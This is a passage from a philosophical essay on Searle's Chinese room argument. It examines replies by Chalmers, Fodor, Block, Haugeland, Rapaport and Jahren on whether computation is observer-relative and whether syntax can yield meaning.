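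Chalmers allows for cases like this. He says that knowledge, and on some accounts belief, depends partly on the environment, and that a program can fix only the contribution that a brain would make. Searle can't make much use of this exception, because he also thinks that content comes from inside the head. Chalmers had already quoted Searle's statement that he could have exactly the same mental states if he were a brain in a vat. They disagree about whether content comes from the brain's biology, as Searle thinks, or from its organisation, as Chalmers thinks.

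Putnam's permutation argument is a problem for both answers. Reading "Paris" as referring to Rome changes nothing inside the speaker, so the speaker's causal organisation fits both readings. The speaker's biochemistry fits both too, and Searle has not explained how it could make a thought be about Paris rather than Rome. Chalmers can accept that something outside the head helps settle which city a thought is about. He would then be claiming that the right program guarantees *a* mind, but not that it guarantees thoughts about any particular city.

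### Is the man in the room running the program?

Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind, tried to refute the Chinese room argument by denying that the room contains a running program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1991 that a system instantiates a program only if its symbols are the proximate, or immediate, causes of their effects. In the room, a symbol has no effect until the man looks at it, finds the rule and decides to follow it. Fodor concluded that the room does not instantiate the same machine as a Chinese speaker's brain. If he is right, the man's failure to understand Chinese is irrelevant to whether a true equivalent of that brain would understand it.

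Searle had listed a similar objection in his 1990 article, that a conscious agent who goes through the steps is no longer implementing a program. He answered Fodor in the same volume, calling the criticism "perhaps the most desperate" of the "zillions" he had received. He understood Fodor to be claiming that the man fails to implement the program's steps precisely because he sets out to implement them. Searle said Fodor gave "no argument for this extraordinary claim".

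The history of computing supports Searle here. In 1948, Turing described a "paper machine", a set of simple written instructions that a person carries out by hand. He wrote one that played chess, and the person following it did not need to know how to play. During the war, he had also written instructions for human workers, who were then called "computers". Fodor's definition implies that none of these people ran a program.

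The definition is also difficult to apply to electronic machines. Many transistors change state between the appearance of one symbol in a computer's memory and the next. Some programs run only because another program, called an interpreter, reads each instruction and carries it out. Fodor needs to explain why an interpreter is an acceptable link in the chain and a man is not. Unreliability doesn't distinguish them, since the man might get bored and stop, and an interpreter can crash. Under Chalmers's definition, the man implements the program as long as he would reliably have followed the rules for other inputs too, just as the man with the coin does.

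Chalmers therefore defends computationalism the opposite way, arguing that the man does run the program and that the whole system understands Chinese. He imagines replacing each neuron in a brain with a tiny demon that does the same causal work. One demon then takes over the work of two neighbouring neurons, and the merging continues until a single demon maintains the whole pattern with marks on paper. If the dancing qualia argument is sound, the brain's experiences persist through every step. They belong to the system, and the demon doesn't share them, just as he wouldn't share the experiences of an ant that crawled inside his skull.

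Fodor's reply is consistent with the common judgement that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but he has to exclude some systems that follow every step of the program. Chalmers includes them, so he has to accept that a man with a pencil and a lot of paper could create a second mind. Even if Fodor were right, he would have answered only the Chinese room story, because the man plays no part in the chess argument, which applies equally to an electronic computer in which every symbol acts directly on the next.

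## Does a machine have a syntax of its own?

A machine's physical states change in regular ways, but its users partly decide which states count as 1 and which as 0. Searle drew the much stronger conclusion that nothing has a syntax unless somebody treats it as having one. If he is right, strong AI fails for a reason unrelated to meaning, but his earlier statement that a computer has "a syntax but no semantics" is also wrong.

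### Syntax and physics

Someone can accept that syntax is not enough for a mind and still think the brain is a digital computer. On this view, the brain stores something like sentences and processes them by their form, and something else gives them their meaning. Searle (1990) called this view cognitivism and attacked it in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association that March, two months after the *Scientific American* article.

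Searle compares computers with carburettors. People can make a carburettor out of brass or steel but not out of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only needs parts that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and Pylyshyn had written that a group of trained pigeons could do the job. Searle thinks this has two consequences:

- Everything is a digital computer, because people can describe any object in terms of 0s and 1s. His example is the wall that is running WordStar because of a pattern in its molecules. If the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any program that the brain runs.
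- Syntax is not intrinsic to physics. Being a 0 is not a physical feature like mass. It is *observer-relative*, which means that it is true of a thing only because someone uses or describes the thing in a certain way. People might find an object in nature with the shape of a chair, but it would not be functioning as a chair unless somebody used it or regarded it as one.

Searle thinks the second consequence is the serious one. He expects that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations among a program's states. But he thinks somebody would still have to decide what counts as a 0. He says this argument differs from the Chinese room, which showed that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and that he should have seen it ten years earlier.

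Some readers make the second consequence depend on the first. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* reconstructs the reasoning this way, so that refuting the wall example would be enough to answer Searle. Preston, who criticises the claim about observers, treats it as a separate argument, which is closer to what Searle wrote. A much simpler device than the wall shows why the two are separate.

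### One gate, two readings

A logic gate is a small device that takes two inputs and gives one output. Suppose the voltage on each wire is either high or low, and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
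| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

In the third column the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the fourth column the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Block gives a version of this example with 4 and 7 volts in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. He defends the computer model of the mind but agrees that engineers assign the 1 to one of the voltages by convention.

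The choice affects larger circuits too. Block describes a circuit that adds two binary digits. It sends both digits to an AND gate, which gives the left-hand digit of the answer, and to a "difference detector", which gives the right-hand digit and outputs a 1 only when the two inputs differ. If high is 1, two high inputs give 10, which is binary for 2, so the circuit computes 1 + 1 = 2. If high is 0, the same inputs are both 0. The AND gate's output is high, which is now a 0, and the difference detector's output is low, which is now a 1, so the answer is 01, or 1. On this reading, the circuit adds the two digits plus one, turning 0 and 0 into 1, 0 and 1 into 2, and 1 and 1 into 3.

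Nothing in the circuit makes it an adder rather than an adder-plus-one. The chess argument had a similar form, but it was about what the symbols mean, whereas here people can disagree about which symbols are there.

### What would have happened with other inputs

Block thinks the wall argument makes it too easy to match an object to a program. Suppose we label two features of the wall 0 and 1, and label some feature of the wall a moment later 1. The wall has then supposedly computed that 0 + 1 = 1. But Block, like Chalmers, requires the match to hold for other inputs too. If both inputs had been 0, the output would have had to be 0, and we have no reason to believe it would have been.

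Scheutz (1998) describes a related criticism by Copeland. If "implements a program" is defined loosely enough, one can prove that the wall implements WordStar, but only by interpreting the terms for a computer's parts in a non-standard way. For example, "the memory" might have to mean one set of molecules now and an unrelated set a moment later.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop replied to Chalmers that any open physical system passes through a series of states that matches one run of a program on one particular input. He also thought that what would have happened with other inputs could not affect whether something is conscious. If an engineer removes every part of a conscious machine that a particular run does not use, the machine still goes through the same steps on that run, but by Chalmers's definition it is no longer running the program. It is hard to believe that removing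 unused parts could end an experience.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that consciousness consists in running a program, but a much weaker objection to Block's point about which program a machine is running. If someone removes the parts of a calculator that handle subtraction while it is adding, the calculator can no longer subtract, even if the user never notices.

The appeal to other inputs does not help with the gate, because the table already covers every possible input and both readings are correct on all four rows. Block accepts that what a device computes is partly up to us, but he says it is "not totally up to us", since a rock is not a difference detector on any reasonable interpretation. He is right that people have far less freedom to choose an interpretation than the wall example suggests, but Searle can still say that they have some.

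### Writing and reading symbols

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Haugeland argued in a 2002 reply to Searle that a symbol requires a system that can write it and systematically read it back. A chance pattern among a wall's molecules isn't a symbol, because nothing can store a letter there and retrieve it later. A memory chip stores and retrieves letters reliably, whether or not anyone is watching.

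The gate passes Haugeland's test, since other circuits can set its voltages and detect them, so it has two kinds of symbol, high and low. The test does not determine which one is the 1, but syntax may not require this. Syntax in Searle's sense depends only on the shapes of symbols. High and low voltages are the gate's "shapes", and the first two columns of the table completely describe how it responds to them. The difference between AND and OR appears only when someone takes one voltage to stand for 1, or for "true". A computationalist can therefore say that the gate has a definite syntax and is another example of semantics not being intrinsic to syntax.

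In 2018 the philosopher Joe Dewhurst defended a similar view, that the gate is one kind of device whichever logical function people use it for. But if the voltages themselves identify the device, a gate that works by water pressure would be a different kind of gate, and the same program could not run on both. To avoid this, a computationalist can say that two machines have the same syntax if their tables match once the symbols of one are consistently renamed. This is the only natural option for someone who thinks that names don't matter, and it still excludes the wall.

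A gate with three voltages is harder for her. Suppose the output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If medium and high both count as 1, the gate computes OR. If only high counts as 1, it computes AND. This time, renaming the symbols does not turn one reading into the other, because medium and high are the same symbol on the first reading and different symbols on the second.

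Shagrir challenges Chalmers's theory of implementation with cases in which one device runs two computations at once. These cases don't show that computation depends on observers, because the physical facts determine that the three-level gate fits both tables, just as a field can be both rectangular and the size of a football pitch. But they do make strong AI stranger. If one machine could run two programs at once and each guaranteed a mind, the machine would have to have two minds.

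### Not defined in physics

In his summary, Searle argues that physical features don't define "symbol" and "same symbol", and that observers therefore assign computation to physical things instead of discovering it in them. According to the encyclopedia, Georges Rey, who also replied in 2002, rejected this inference. In his view, even though physics doesn't define a logical 1, it doesn't follow that whether something is a logical 1 depends on an observer.

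Rey is right, because physics has no definition of a volcano or a kidney either, yet volcanoes erupted before there was anyone to describe them. The mistake is easy to make because Searle uses "intrinsic" in several ways. White quotes the philosopher Ronald Endicott, who complained of Searle's "exasperating proliferation of meanings" for the word. Sometimes a feature is intrinsic to physics if lower-level physical features determine it, and sometimes if the vocabulary of physics can define it. More often, Searle means that the feature is real rather than dependent on an observer. Endicott, who discusses these arguments in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), says that the new claim is about whether a machine has symbols at all, whereas Searle's earlier claim was about whether its symbols settle what it means.

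Rey's reply shows that Searle needs some other reason to think that being a 1 is like being a chair rather than a volcano, though it does not settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. The two-level gate gives him a reason to think this about the names "1" and "0", but not about the difference between high and low.

### Newer tests for physical computation

Recent writers have looked for tests that would exclude walls without relying on anyone's opinion. An online essay, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, uses computational complexity, the study of how much work it takes to solve a problem, to argue that such examples fail. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the best-known argument of this kind in 2011. He argued that anyone matching the states of a waterfall to good chess moves would have to work out the moves themselves, so the waterfall contributes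 nothing. Similarly, nobody could use Searle's wall to write a letter without first running WordStar on something else to find out which molecules to look at.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose a stricter condition in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). The physical states must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states people match them with. The wall fails this condition because its molecules contain no information about WordStar until someone supplies the matching.

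Neither test determines whether a device computes AND or OR. Swapping the labels 1 and 0 takes almost no work, and high and low carry the same information whichever one is called 1. But the tests make Searle's general conclusion less plausible, since they identify physical differences between a computer and a wall.

### Who reads the 0s and 1s?

Searle also accuses cognitivists of relying on a homunculus, a little person inside the head who reads the brain's symbols. Dennett's reply is that a task can be broken down into levels, each needing a stupider homunculus than the one above, until the lowest needs none. For example, a computer multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, which it does by simple operations on binary digits, and at the bottom there are only switches that flip between two states.

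Searle answers that even the lowest level is supposed to consist of 0s and 1s, so somebody still has to treat the switches that way. An ordinary computer's user does this, but a brain has no user. He compares asking how the visual system computes distance to asking how a nail computes how far to travel into the wood. People can describe the nail as computing something, but the nail just moves. This argument works against anyone who thinks a computational description is enough to make something a computer. Someone who accepts Haugeland's test can reply that a switch responds differently to high and low without anyone reading them, and that a nail has no symbols to write or read.

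Searle also objects that a program explains nothing about what a machine does, because the program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. He thinks we can explain a key's effect by saying that the computer was running the text editor vi only because we know that someone programmed the computer. He compares this to explaining why a book begins with a remark about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*.

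Block's example of a peg and a hole, borrowed from Putnam, suggests that a program can explain a machine's behaviour even if its circuits do too. A rigid round peg one inch across will not go through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch, because the sides of the hole are only about 0.71 inches long. This explains why the peg doesn't fit without mentioning molecules, and it applies to pegs of any rigid material. Similarly, Block argues, a program explains the behaviour of machines with very different circuits. If the lower level always replaced the higher one, quantum physics would replace explanations in terms of circuits too. Searle can object that the peg's shape doesn't depend on an observer, so the comparison assumes that a machine's program doesn't either. But then his claim that programs don't explain a machine's behaviour depends entirely on his claim that syntax depends on an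 observer.

### What happens to the axioms

If running a program is observer-relative, there is a short argument against strong AI:

1. Whether a thing is running a program depends on how someone uses or describes it.
2. Whether a thing has a mind does not depend on this. A man in pain would still be in pain if nobody else had ever thought about him.
3. So having a mind does not consist in running a program.

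This argument doesn't need Axiom 3 or the Chinese room. Searle says that cognitivism, the claim that the brain is a digital computer, "does not get up to the level of falsehood" because it has no clear sense, and he compares it to asking whether the brain is an abacus. By the same standard, strong AI would lack clear content, since it would make having a mind depend on a fact that does not exist.

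This goes too far even if step 1 is true. The claim that a piece of paper is money is observer-relative but clear. If computation is like money, the brain is a computer for anyone who describes it as one, as Searle had said two months earlier, and strong AI is simply false. Step 1 is also stronger than the gate example justifies. People can choose what to call a machine's symbols, and sometimes how to group its states, but they can't make it follow any rules they like.

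Searle's second argument also affects Axiom 1. Programs are still formal when considered as abstract rules, but the proof of Conclusion 1 also needs the claim that whether a machine runs a program depends only on its symbols and how they change. If the second argument is right, a machine has symbols only because people treat it as having them, and Axiom 1 would describe how we use the machine rather than the machine itself. Searle accepts this, saying that the hardware has no intrinsic syntax *or* semantics, and that his original argument was wrong to assume that the syntactic description of a computer was unproblematic.

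Searle can still hold both arguments if the first is about what would follow *if* machines had symbols. Someone can consistently say that a cheque is forged and that it would not have covered the debt even if it had been genuine. Searle seems to have something like this in mind, since he begins the address by repeating the first argument and calling it decisive. But he cannot use both arguments to describe the same computer, because it would have a syntax in the first and none in the second.

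The second argument also changes the relation between the man in the Chinese room and an electronic computer. Searle says that when a person consciously follows the steps of a program, the program is part of what causes the person's behaviour, whether or not anyone observes it. An electronic computer only behaves *as if* it were following rules. So the man runs the program in a fuller sense than the computer does. This helps Searle, because if understanding does not arise when the program is run in the fuller sense, it is hard to see why it would arise when the program depends on an observer. But a computationalist can now reply that the man and the computer are not doing the same thing, which complicates Searle's inference from the man to every other computer.

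## Could symbols get their meaning from other symbols?

Axiom 3 implies that even if a machine has symbols of its own, no amount of manipulating them could give it content. Most of the axiom's critics have said only that Searle failed to establish it, but William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, says that it is false. Searle once asked whether anyone was willing to say "straight out" that formal symbols are really the same as the contents of thoughts. Rapaport quotes the question and answers "Yes" in the abstract of *Understanding Understanding* (1995), as given in *Publications*, his annotated list of his work.

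Rapaport calls his theory *syntactic semantics*. In *Searle's Experiments with Thought* (1986), he said that several objections to the Chinese room missed the point, and he offered a stronger one based on a distinction between syntactic and semantic understanding. In *Syntactic semantics* (1988), he accepted that understanding a language takes some kind of semantic interpretation, but argued that this kind "only involves syntactic symbol manipulation", which computers can do. In *What Did You Mean by That?* (2003), he described syntactic semantics as the theory behind virtually all AI research, or at least the part that tries to explain thinking as computation.

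### Bringing the world inside

In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, Rapaport (2007) uses definitions that the philosopher Charles Morris gave in 1938.

1. Semantics is about relations between two domains, such as words and the things they stand for. Syntax is about relations within a single domain, such as those between words and other words.
2. A thinker has direct access only to her own internal states. She can deal with a hamburger only through the perceptions and ideas that it causes in her.
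3. So the two domains that she can relate to each other are both internal. One contains her representations of words, and the other contains her representations of things.
4. Together they form one system, and the link between a word and a thing is now a relation within that system. By Morris's definition, the link is syntactic.
5. Computers can follow syntactic relations, so a computer can have the same kind of semantics as a person.

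Rapaport borrows an example from the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene, who argued that the mind may represent numbers in three ways: as spoken words, Arabic numerals and positions on a number line. The number line represents how large 7 is, so it gives meaning to the word "seven" and the numeral "7". But the number line is in the head too, and it is made of the same kind of neurons as the other two representations.

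Step 2 is the most controversial. Rapaport supports it with a version of the argument from illusion. Someone looking at a mirage seems to see water that isn't there, and the experience could be the same if the water were real. Defenders of the argument conclude that in both cases the person is directly aware only of the experience. Rapaport expects a "legion of readers" to disagree.

### A hamburger in the network

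Rapaport and his colleagues at Buffalo work with SNePS, a program that stores information as a network of nodes joined by labelled arrows. The network holds the beliefs of a simulated thinker called Cassie. In Rapaport's simplest example, Cassie believes that humans are mammals. One node stands for the word "humans" and another for the concept the word expresses. Two more nodes do the same for "mammals", and a fifth stands for the belief that the first concept falls under the second.

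Suppose that Cassie also has a camera. The word "hamburger" could then enter a network of this kind as follows.

| Node | What produces it | Links to other nodes |
|---|---|---|
| W | Cassie reads the word "hamburger" | W expresses C |
| C | Cassie needs a concept for W to express | C is a kind of F |
| F | Cassie has already learned the word "food" | People leave F uneaten when it is burned |
| V | The camera points at a hamburger | V is an example of C |

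If someone asks whether there is any food in the room, Cassie starts from V, follows the links to C and F, and answers yes. If she reads Schank's story about the man whose hamburger was burned to a crisp, she goes from W to C to F and answers that he probably didn't eat it. The program does this by matching nodes and arrows, and it would work just as well if a programmer replaced every node's name with a number. Rapaport makes the same point about the English labels on the arrows in SNePS, which help human readers but give Cassie no information.

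For Cassie, the link from W through C to V plays the same role as the link between the word "hamburger" and a real hamburger, but it is entirely inside her. On Rapaport's account, she understands "hamburger" because W has a place in a large network that she can use. Understanding therefore comes in degrees and increases with the number of links. Rapaport thinks that a computer can understand greatest common divisors if it can calculate them and has a large enough network of information about them and about mathematics in general. On this view, Searle's computer, which answers "4" without any idea that "4" means 4, would just have too small a network.

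Cassie doesn't have to understand the network itself. Rapaport came across SNePS diagrams whose nodes had Japanese labels, and he felt like the man in the Chinese room because he could manipulate them without knowing what they meant. He decided this didn't matter, because a Japanese-speaking Cassie would only need to understand other things *with* the network, just as people understand things with their neurons but don't know what any particular neuron is doing.

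### Where the chain of understanding ends

Rapaport thinks that we usually understand one domain by interpreting it in terms of another that we already understand. An English speaker might learn the Japanese word *inu* by way of the English word "dog", and understand "dog" by way of her ideas and memories of dogs. But if she always needed a further domain, she would never understand anything, so she must understand at least one domain in terms of itself. This means knowing how its parts relate to one another, which Rapaport calls syntactic understanding. In the abstract of an unfinished book, he concludes, "a bit paradoxically", that semantic understanding *is* syntactic understanding.

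The regress does have to stop somewhere, and people do understand some things in the way Rapaport describes. Knowing what a trump is in whist is just knowing how trumps relate to the other cards. But trumps aren't about anything, and Rapaport has to explain how a system of elements like them could produce a thought that is about something, such as a dog. Searle instead ends the regress with mental states that have content of their own. The regress argument shows that some domain must be understood without the help of another, but not which kind of domain that is.

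### Helen Keller

Rapaport thinks at least one person has been in something like a Chinese room and got out. Helen Keller (1880–1968) became deaf and blind in early childhood, but later graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote three autobiographies. After her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived, Sullivan gave her a doll and spelled "d-o-l-l" into her hand. Keller learned to copy the movements and made them for her mother, but she later wrote that she didn't know she was spelling a word "or even that words existed". She learned to spell "pin", "hat" and "cup" in the same way. Like the man in the room, she was producing the right symbols without understanding them.

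Several weeks later, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands in running water and spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Keller said she then realised that everything has a name. According to Rapaport, she understood the word because she linked her internal representation of the finger movements to her internal representation of the water. Keller already knew water well from everyday life, so she could use it to interpret the movements.

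Keller had also held the doll and felt its name, but this didn't teach her what the name was for. So a thinker needs more than two representations at about the same time. Rapaport's explanation is that Keller came to sort her concepts into words, objects and the *naming relation* between them. SNePS can model this difference. Cassie can have beliefs only about nodes, so if naming is just an arrow, she can use the link between W and C but can't think about it. If naming has its own node, she can believe that things have names.

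This is a plausible account of what Keller learned, but it supports Rapaport less than he thinks. Keller could already feel that water was cold and wet, and she could want to drink it. If these states had content before she knew any words, then she gave the finger movements meaning by linking them to something that already had it. The man in the Chinese room can link his symbols only to other symbols. Searle could accept this account of Keller and still deny that her experience of water consisted of formal symbols.

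### "Just more symbols"

Searle argues against all such proposals that adding links only adds more syntax. He made this point about the robot, whose camera just gives the man inside it more Chinese symbols. Rapaport replies that "more symbols is all that a cognitive agent gets". Everything that reaches a person from the outside world ends up as neurons firing, and people understand things, so he concludes that symbols must be enough for understanding.

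This reply uses "syntactic" in a wider sense than Axiom 3 does. Morris calls a relation syntactic if it holds within one domain, whereas Searle calls a process syntactic if it depends only on the form of symbols, whatever they are made of. Motherhood, for example, is syntactic in Morris's sense because it holds within one domain, human beings. But it isn't syntactic in Searle's sense, because it depends on biology and not only on a person's position in a family tree.

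Morris's definition also makes it too easy to turn semantics into syntax. If we put the word "Paris" and the city of Paris into one collection, the relation between them holds within a single domain and so counts as syntactic, although the relation itself hasn't changed. Rapaport goes further by replacing the city with a representation of it. His argument depends on this replacement, which needs its own defence.

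Rapaport's argument from the human case may therefore show that relations among a person's internal states are enough for understanding. To refute Axiom 3, it would have to show that *formal* relations are enough, so that anything arranged in the same pattern would understand too. Searle thinks that neurons produce understanding through their biochemistry, which a pattern leaves out. Rapaport says that any description of the brain's network, by itself, is purely syntactic. That may be true, but a description can omit something that matters, as a diagram of the blood vessels omits the blood. Rapaport needs a further premise, that only the pattern of a brain's activity matters to understanding. Chalmers argues for a premise of this kind, but Searle rejects it.

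Rapaport's argument still bears on Axiom 3, however. Cassie's links are syntactic in both senses, because the program follows them without regard to meaning and could run on any suitable machine. If Cassie understands "hamburger", Axiom 3 is false in the sense Searle intended. But the main reason to think she does is the comparison with people, which works only in the wider sense of "syntactic".

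### Jahren's record books

In *Can semantics be syntactic?*, Jahren (1990) tested the theory by building it into the Chinese room. Jahren was replying to another of Rapaport's stories, about a Korean professor who knows no English but is a world authority on Shakespeare. The professor reads the plays in excellent Korean translations and writes about them in Korean, and scholars admire his articles in English translation. Rapaport says that the professor understands Shakespeare, not merely a Korean translation. Similarly, he says, a computer that successfully runs a program for understanding language understands the language.

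Jahren thinks the story is convincing only because everyone assumes that the professor knows what his Korean words mean. He thinks Rapaport begs the question, which is whether a computer has that kind of understanding. Jahren is right about the story, but Rapaport's argument about internal states doesn't depend on it.

Jahren compares Cassie with a person by a stronger standard than whether they give the same answers to the same questions. He illustrates it with two ways of solving a pair of equations such as x + y = 5 and x − y = 1. One can add the equations to get 2x = 6, or write them as rows of numbers, (1, 1, 5) and (1, −1, 1), and add the rows to get (2, 0, 6). Each step in one method corresponds to a step in the other. Jahren says that a computer has a mind to the extent that its processing matches a mind's in this way. He also requires a mind to take its symbols to stand for something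 else.

In Jahren's version of the room, the man has record books in which he writes Chinese symbols. The manual has rules for how to order the records, when to change or delete them, and how to use them in composing replies. He does by hand what Cassie's program does. After a long exchange with the people outside, he has many more Chinese characters, but Jahren thinks the man understands no more Chinese than before.

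Jahren argues that the man can't tell what kinds of links he is recording. Rapaport had compared the network to a railway map without station names, an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A traveller can still identify each station by the lines that meet there. But the map keeps the names of the lines, and in the room these are in Chinese too. If the man copies down a sentence about a boy called Chuck, he doesn't know which symbol marks a proper name and which marks a class of things, and he wouldn't understand an explanation of these categories in Chinese. Jahren concludes that definitions within a language are either circular or endless, and that the man needs some non-syntactic understanding before he can begin.

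Jahren reports Rapaport's objection that the grammar of the symbols would reveal their relationships, and so their meanings. Jahren answers that a program can only tell the man to match symbols that have one formal relation in the message with symbols that have some formal relation in the record book, and that instructions that went further would no longer be a program.

Rapaport has a better reply. He thinks the whole system, not the man, understands Chinese, and that the system uses the links without first having to know what kinds of links they are. Jahren's regress shows only that the man couldn't decode the network, and decoding a brain by copying down its neural signals would be equally hard.

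But Rapaport doesn't consistently rely on this reply. He also says that the man in the room would eventually have the experience Keller had after her discovery. He supports this with the example of Library of Congress catalogue numbers, which he never studied. After using them often enough, he worked out that the first letter indicates a subject and that a later one is usually the author's initial. This makes it more believable that the man could learn some Chinese. But Rapaport already knew about books, subjects and authors, and he could go to the shelf and look. The man also brings a lifetime of knowledge with him, so if he worked out what the symbols meant, he would be drawing on more than the program.

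Jahren's other requirement, that a thinker must take its symbols to stand for something, doesn't depend on the man's ignorance. Jahren has seen alligators at the Denver Zoo, but even if he didn't know what an alligator was, he could carry a message about one between two friends. He would then have far fewer links to the word "alligator", yet he would still take it to stand for something his friends were discussing. This suggests that having more links isn't what makes a word stand for something. Rapaport complained that Jahren doesn't explain how people take symbols to stand for things, and Jahren admitted that he couldn't. He said he knew from his own experience that he did so, which is evidence about him but not about Cassie.

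### Real hamburgers

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected in 1990 that a system of this kind is closed, like a dictionary that defines every word using other words. Rapaport answers that a dictionary can contain pictures, as Cassie's network contains V, and that the brain is just as closed. If more than one interpretation of the network then fits equally well, he writes, "so be it". He thinks it is enough for a thinker to make some sense of the symbols, as long as her interpretation fits all the evidence so far and she can correct it later. Rapaport can therefore escape the chess argument, but only by giving up the assumption that every thought has a definite content.

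A closed network might also fail to be about hamburgers at all. Suppose one robot works in a restaurant and an identical one works in a shop that sells plastic models of food. They have read the same texts and recorded the same images, and neither has touched what it sees. Their networks are therefore the same, but the networks respond to different things, like the lamps in the hall and the factory. If meaning depends only on internal links, node C means the same thing in both robots.

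*Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport's short summary of the theory, calls the external point of view "otiose", or useless, for understanding cognition. A person whose experience was limited in the same way couldn't tell the difference either, and would reason identically in both places. This is a good defence of studying thought from the inside. But even if people reach the world only through their internal states, it doesn't follow that their thoughts are about those states, or that only those states determine what the thoughts are about. In the 1840s, astronomers inferred another planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had identified it through a telescope. They were thinking about Neptune, even though they had only numbers to go on.

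Rapaport finds it hard to see how a thinker could use a relation that is neither in her mind nor among the things she is trying to understand. But a relation can hold without anyone using it. Two people can be cousins without knowing it, and a thought could be about hamburgers because of its history, even if the thinker doesn't know that history. Causal theorists of reference hold a similar view.

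Rapaport also replies that if relations to the outside world do matter, a computer could have them too. He is right, and this is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that no machine could ever mean anything. But the robot in the restaurant and the robot in the shop run the same program. If only one of them has thoughts about hamburgers, the difference doesn't come from the program, and Axiom 3 is true of such thoughts.

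## Could meaning come from a state's role in thought or its links to the world?

Meaning could come from either, but only the theory that it comes from a state's role in thought contradicts Axiom 3. Someone who thinks meaning comes from links to the world can accept Axiom 3 and Conclusion 1, and still expect a computer with the right links to mean something by its symbols. Dennett questions Axiom 2 instead, because he doubts that human thoughts have the kind of content Searle says they have.

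### Meaning as a role in thought

*Conceptual role semantics* is the view that a state's meaning comes from what leads to it and what it leads to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, on every version of the view an item's meaning lies in its use, not in what it consists of or what accompanies it. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that the role includes the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, classes his own theory as a version of this view.

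The clearest case is the logical word "and". *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, by Chalmers, gives the role that a mental symbol AND must play to mean this:

- A thinker who accepts both P and Q goes on to accept "P AND Q".
- A thinker who accepts "P AND Q" goes on to accept each of its two parts.

Suppose that these steps never lead from truths to a falsehood. By the first step, "P AND Q" is true whenever P and Q are both true. By the second, "P AND Q" is false whenever either part is false, because otherwise the step would lead from a truth to a falsehood. So "P AND Q" is true exactly when both parts are true, which is what "and" means, and this follows without anyone defining the word or pointing to anything in the world.

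A program can make a machine follow these steps. If that guaranteed that one of the machine's symbols meant "and", it would be a small counterexample to Axiom 3. But the symbol means "and" only if the machine accepts the sentences it stores. If it stores the sentences it rejects, the same steps lead from rejecting P and rejecting Q to rejecting the whole, and from rejecting the whole to rejecting each part. A sentence that is false exactly when both parts are false is "P or Q", so the symbol means "or". The logic gate that computes either AND or OR has the same ambiguity.

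A supporter of the theory can answer that accepting has a role too. If someone accepts that it is raining and wants to stay dry, they take an umbrella, and if they reject it, they leave the umbrella at home. This is a reasonable answer, but the role now includes objects in the world, such as umbrellas, that are not part of a program by itself.

Block distinguishes a weak form of the theory, in which a state has *some* meaning because of its role in a thinker's psychology, from a strong form, in which that role also determines *which* meaning it has. The weak form is enough for Block to defend the reply that the whole room understands Chinese. The chess argument does not count against the weak form, because it is about what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. But defenders of strong AI need the strong form, because they wanted machines that understand stories about hamburgers.

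### Kiwis and Napoleon

"And" doesn't refer to anything, so the theory can explain it much more easily than a word like "kiwi". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer's state might represent kiwis because of its connections to the states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. The state for "flightless" might in turn be a negation applied to "capable of airborne self-propulsion". Emus and penguins are also flightless birds, so the network needs many more links to distinguish kiwis from them, and each link leads to another symbol whose meaning also needs an explanation.

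Block thinks this sort of circle can be harmless. Physics students learn "force", "mass", "momentum" and "kinetic energy" together by using them to solve problems, because no definitions of these words exist outside the circle. He is probably right about how students learn the words. But they also push trolleys and read scales, so the example doesn't show that a circle of symbols would mean anything without these activities.

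Fodor objected that theories of this kind confuse words with what the words stand for. He compared this to claiming that "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means a list of directions for looking the sentence up at the New York Public Library. Following the directions would lead to more words, but never to Napoleon or Waterloo. Block replied that a word's role is more than the word itself, and that roles can extend outside the machine. The first reply is fair, but a role that consists only of links to other words still doesn't single out a particular French emperor. The second reply is stronger because it brings in the world, but a defender of strong AI can't appeal to the world.

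### Inner and outer meaning

Many philosophers who like conceptual roles therefore combine them with something else. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) distinguishes two aspects of meaning. *Narrow* meaning depends only on what is in a person's head, while *wide* meaning depends on which things in the world her words refer to.

Block imagines a teenager who believes that Michael Jackson struts. A girl on a distant planet is a particle-for-particle duplicate of her. This girl's hero is another performer with the same name and looks, but he can't strut, so a stuntman does it for him. The two girls' thoughts have the same narrow meaning, which explains why they have the same fantasies and buy the same kind of tickets. But only the girl on Earth is right, because the two thoughts are about different men.

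Thoughts with the same wide meaning can also play different roles in thinking. When Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over" or "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", the two thoughts have the same wide meaning because both are about him. But if he has come to believe he is Napoleon, only the first will make him jump out of the way.

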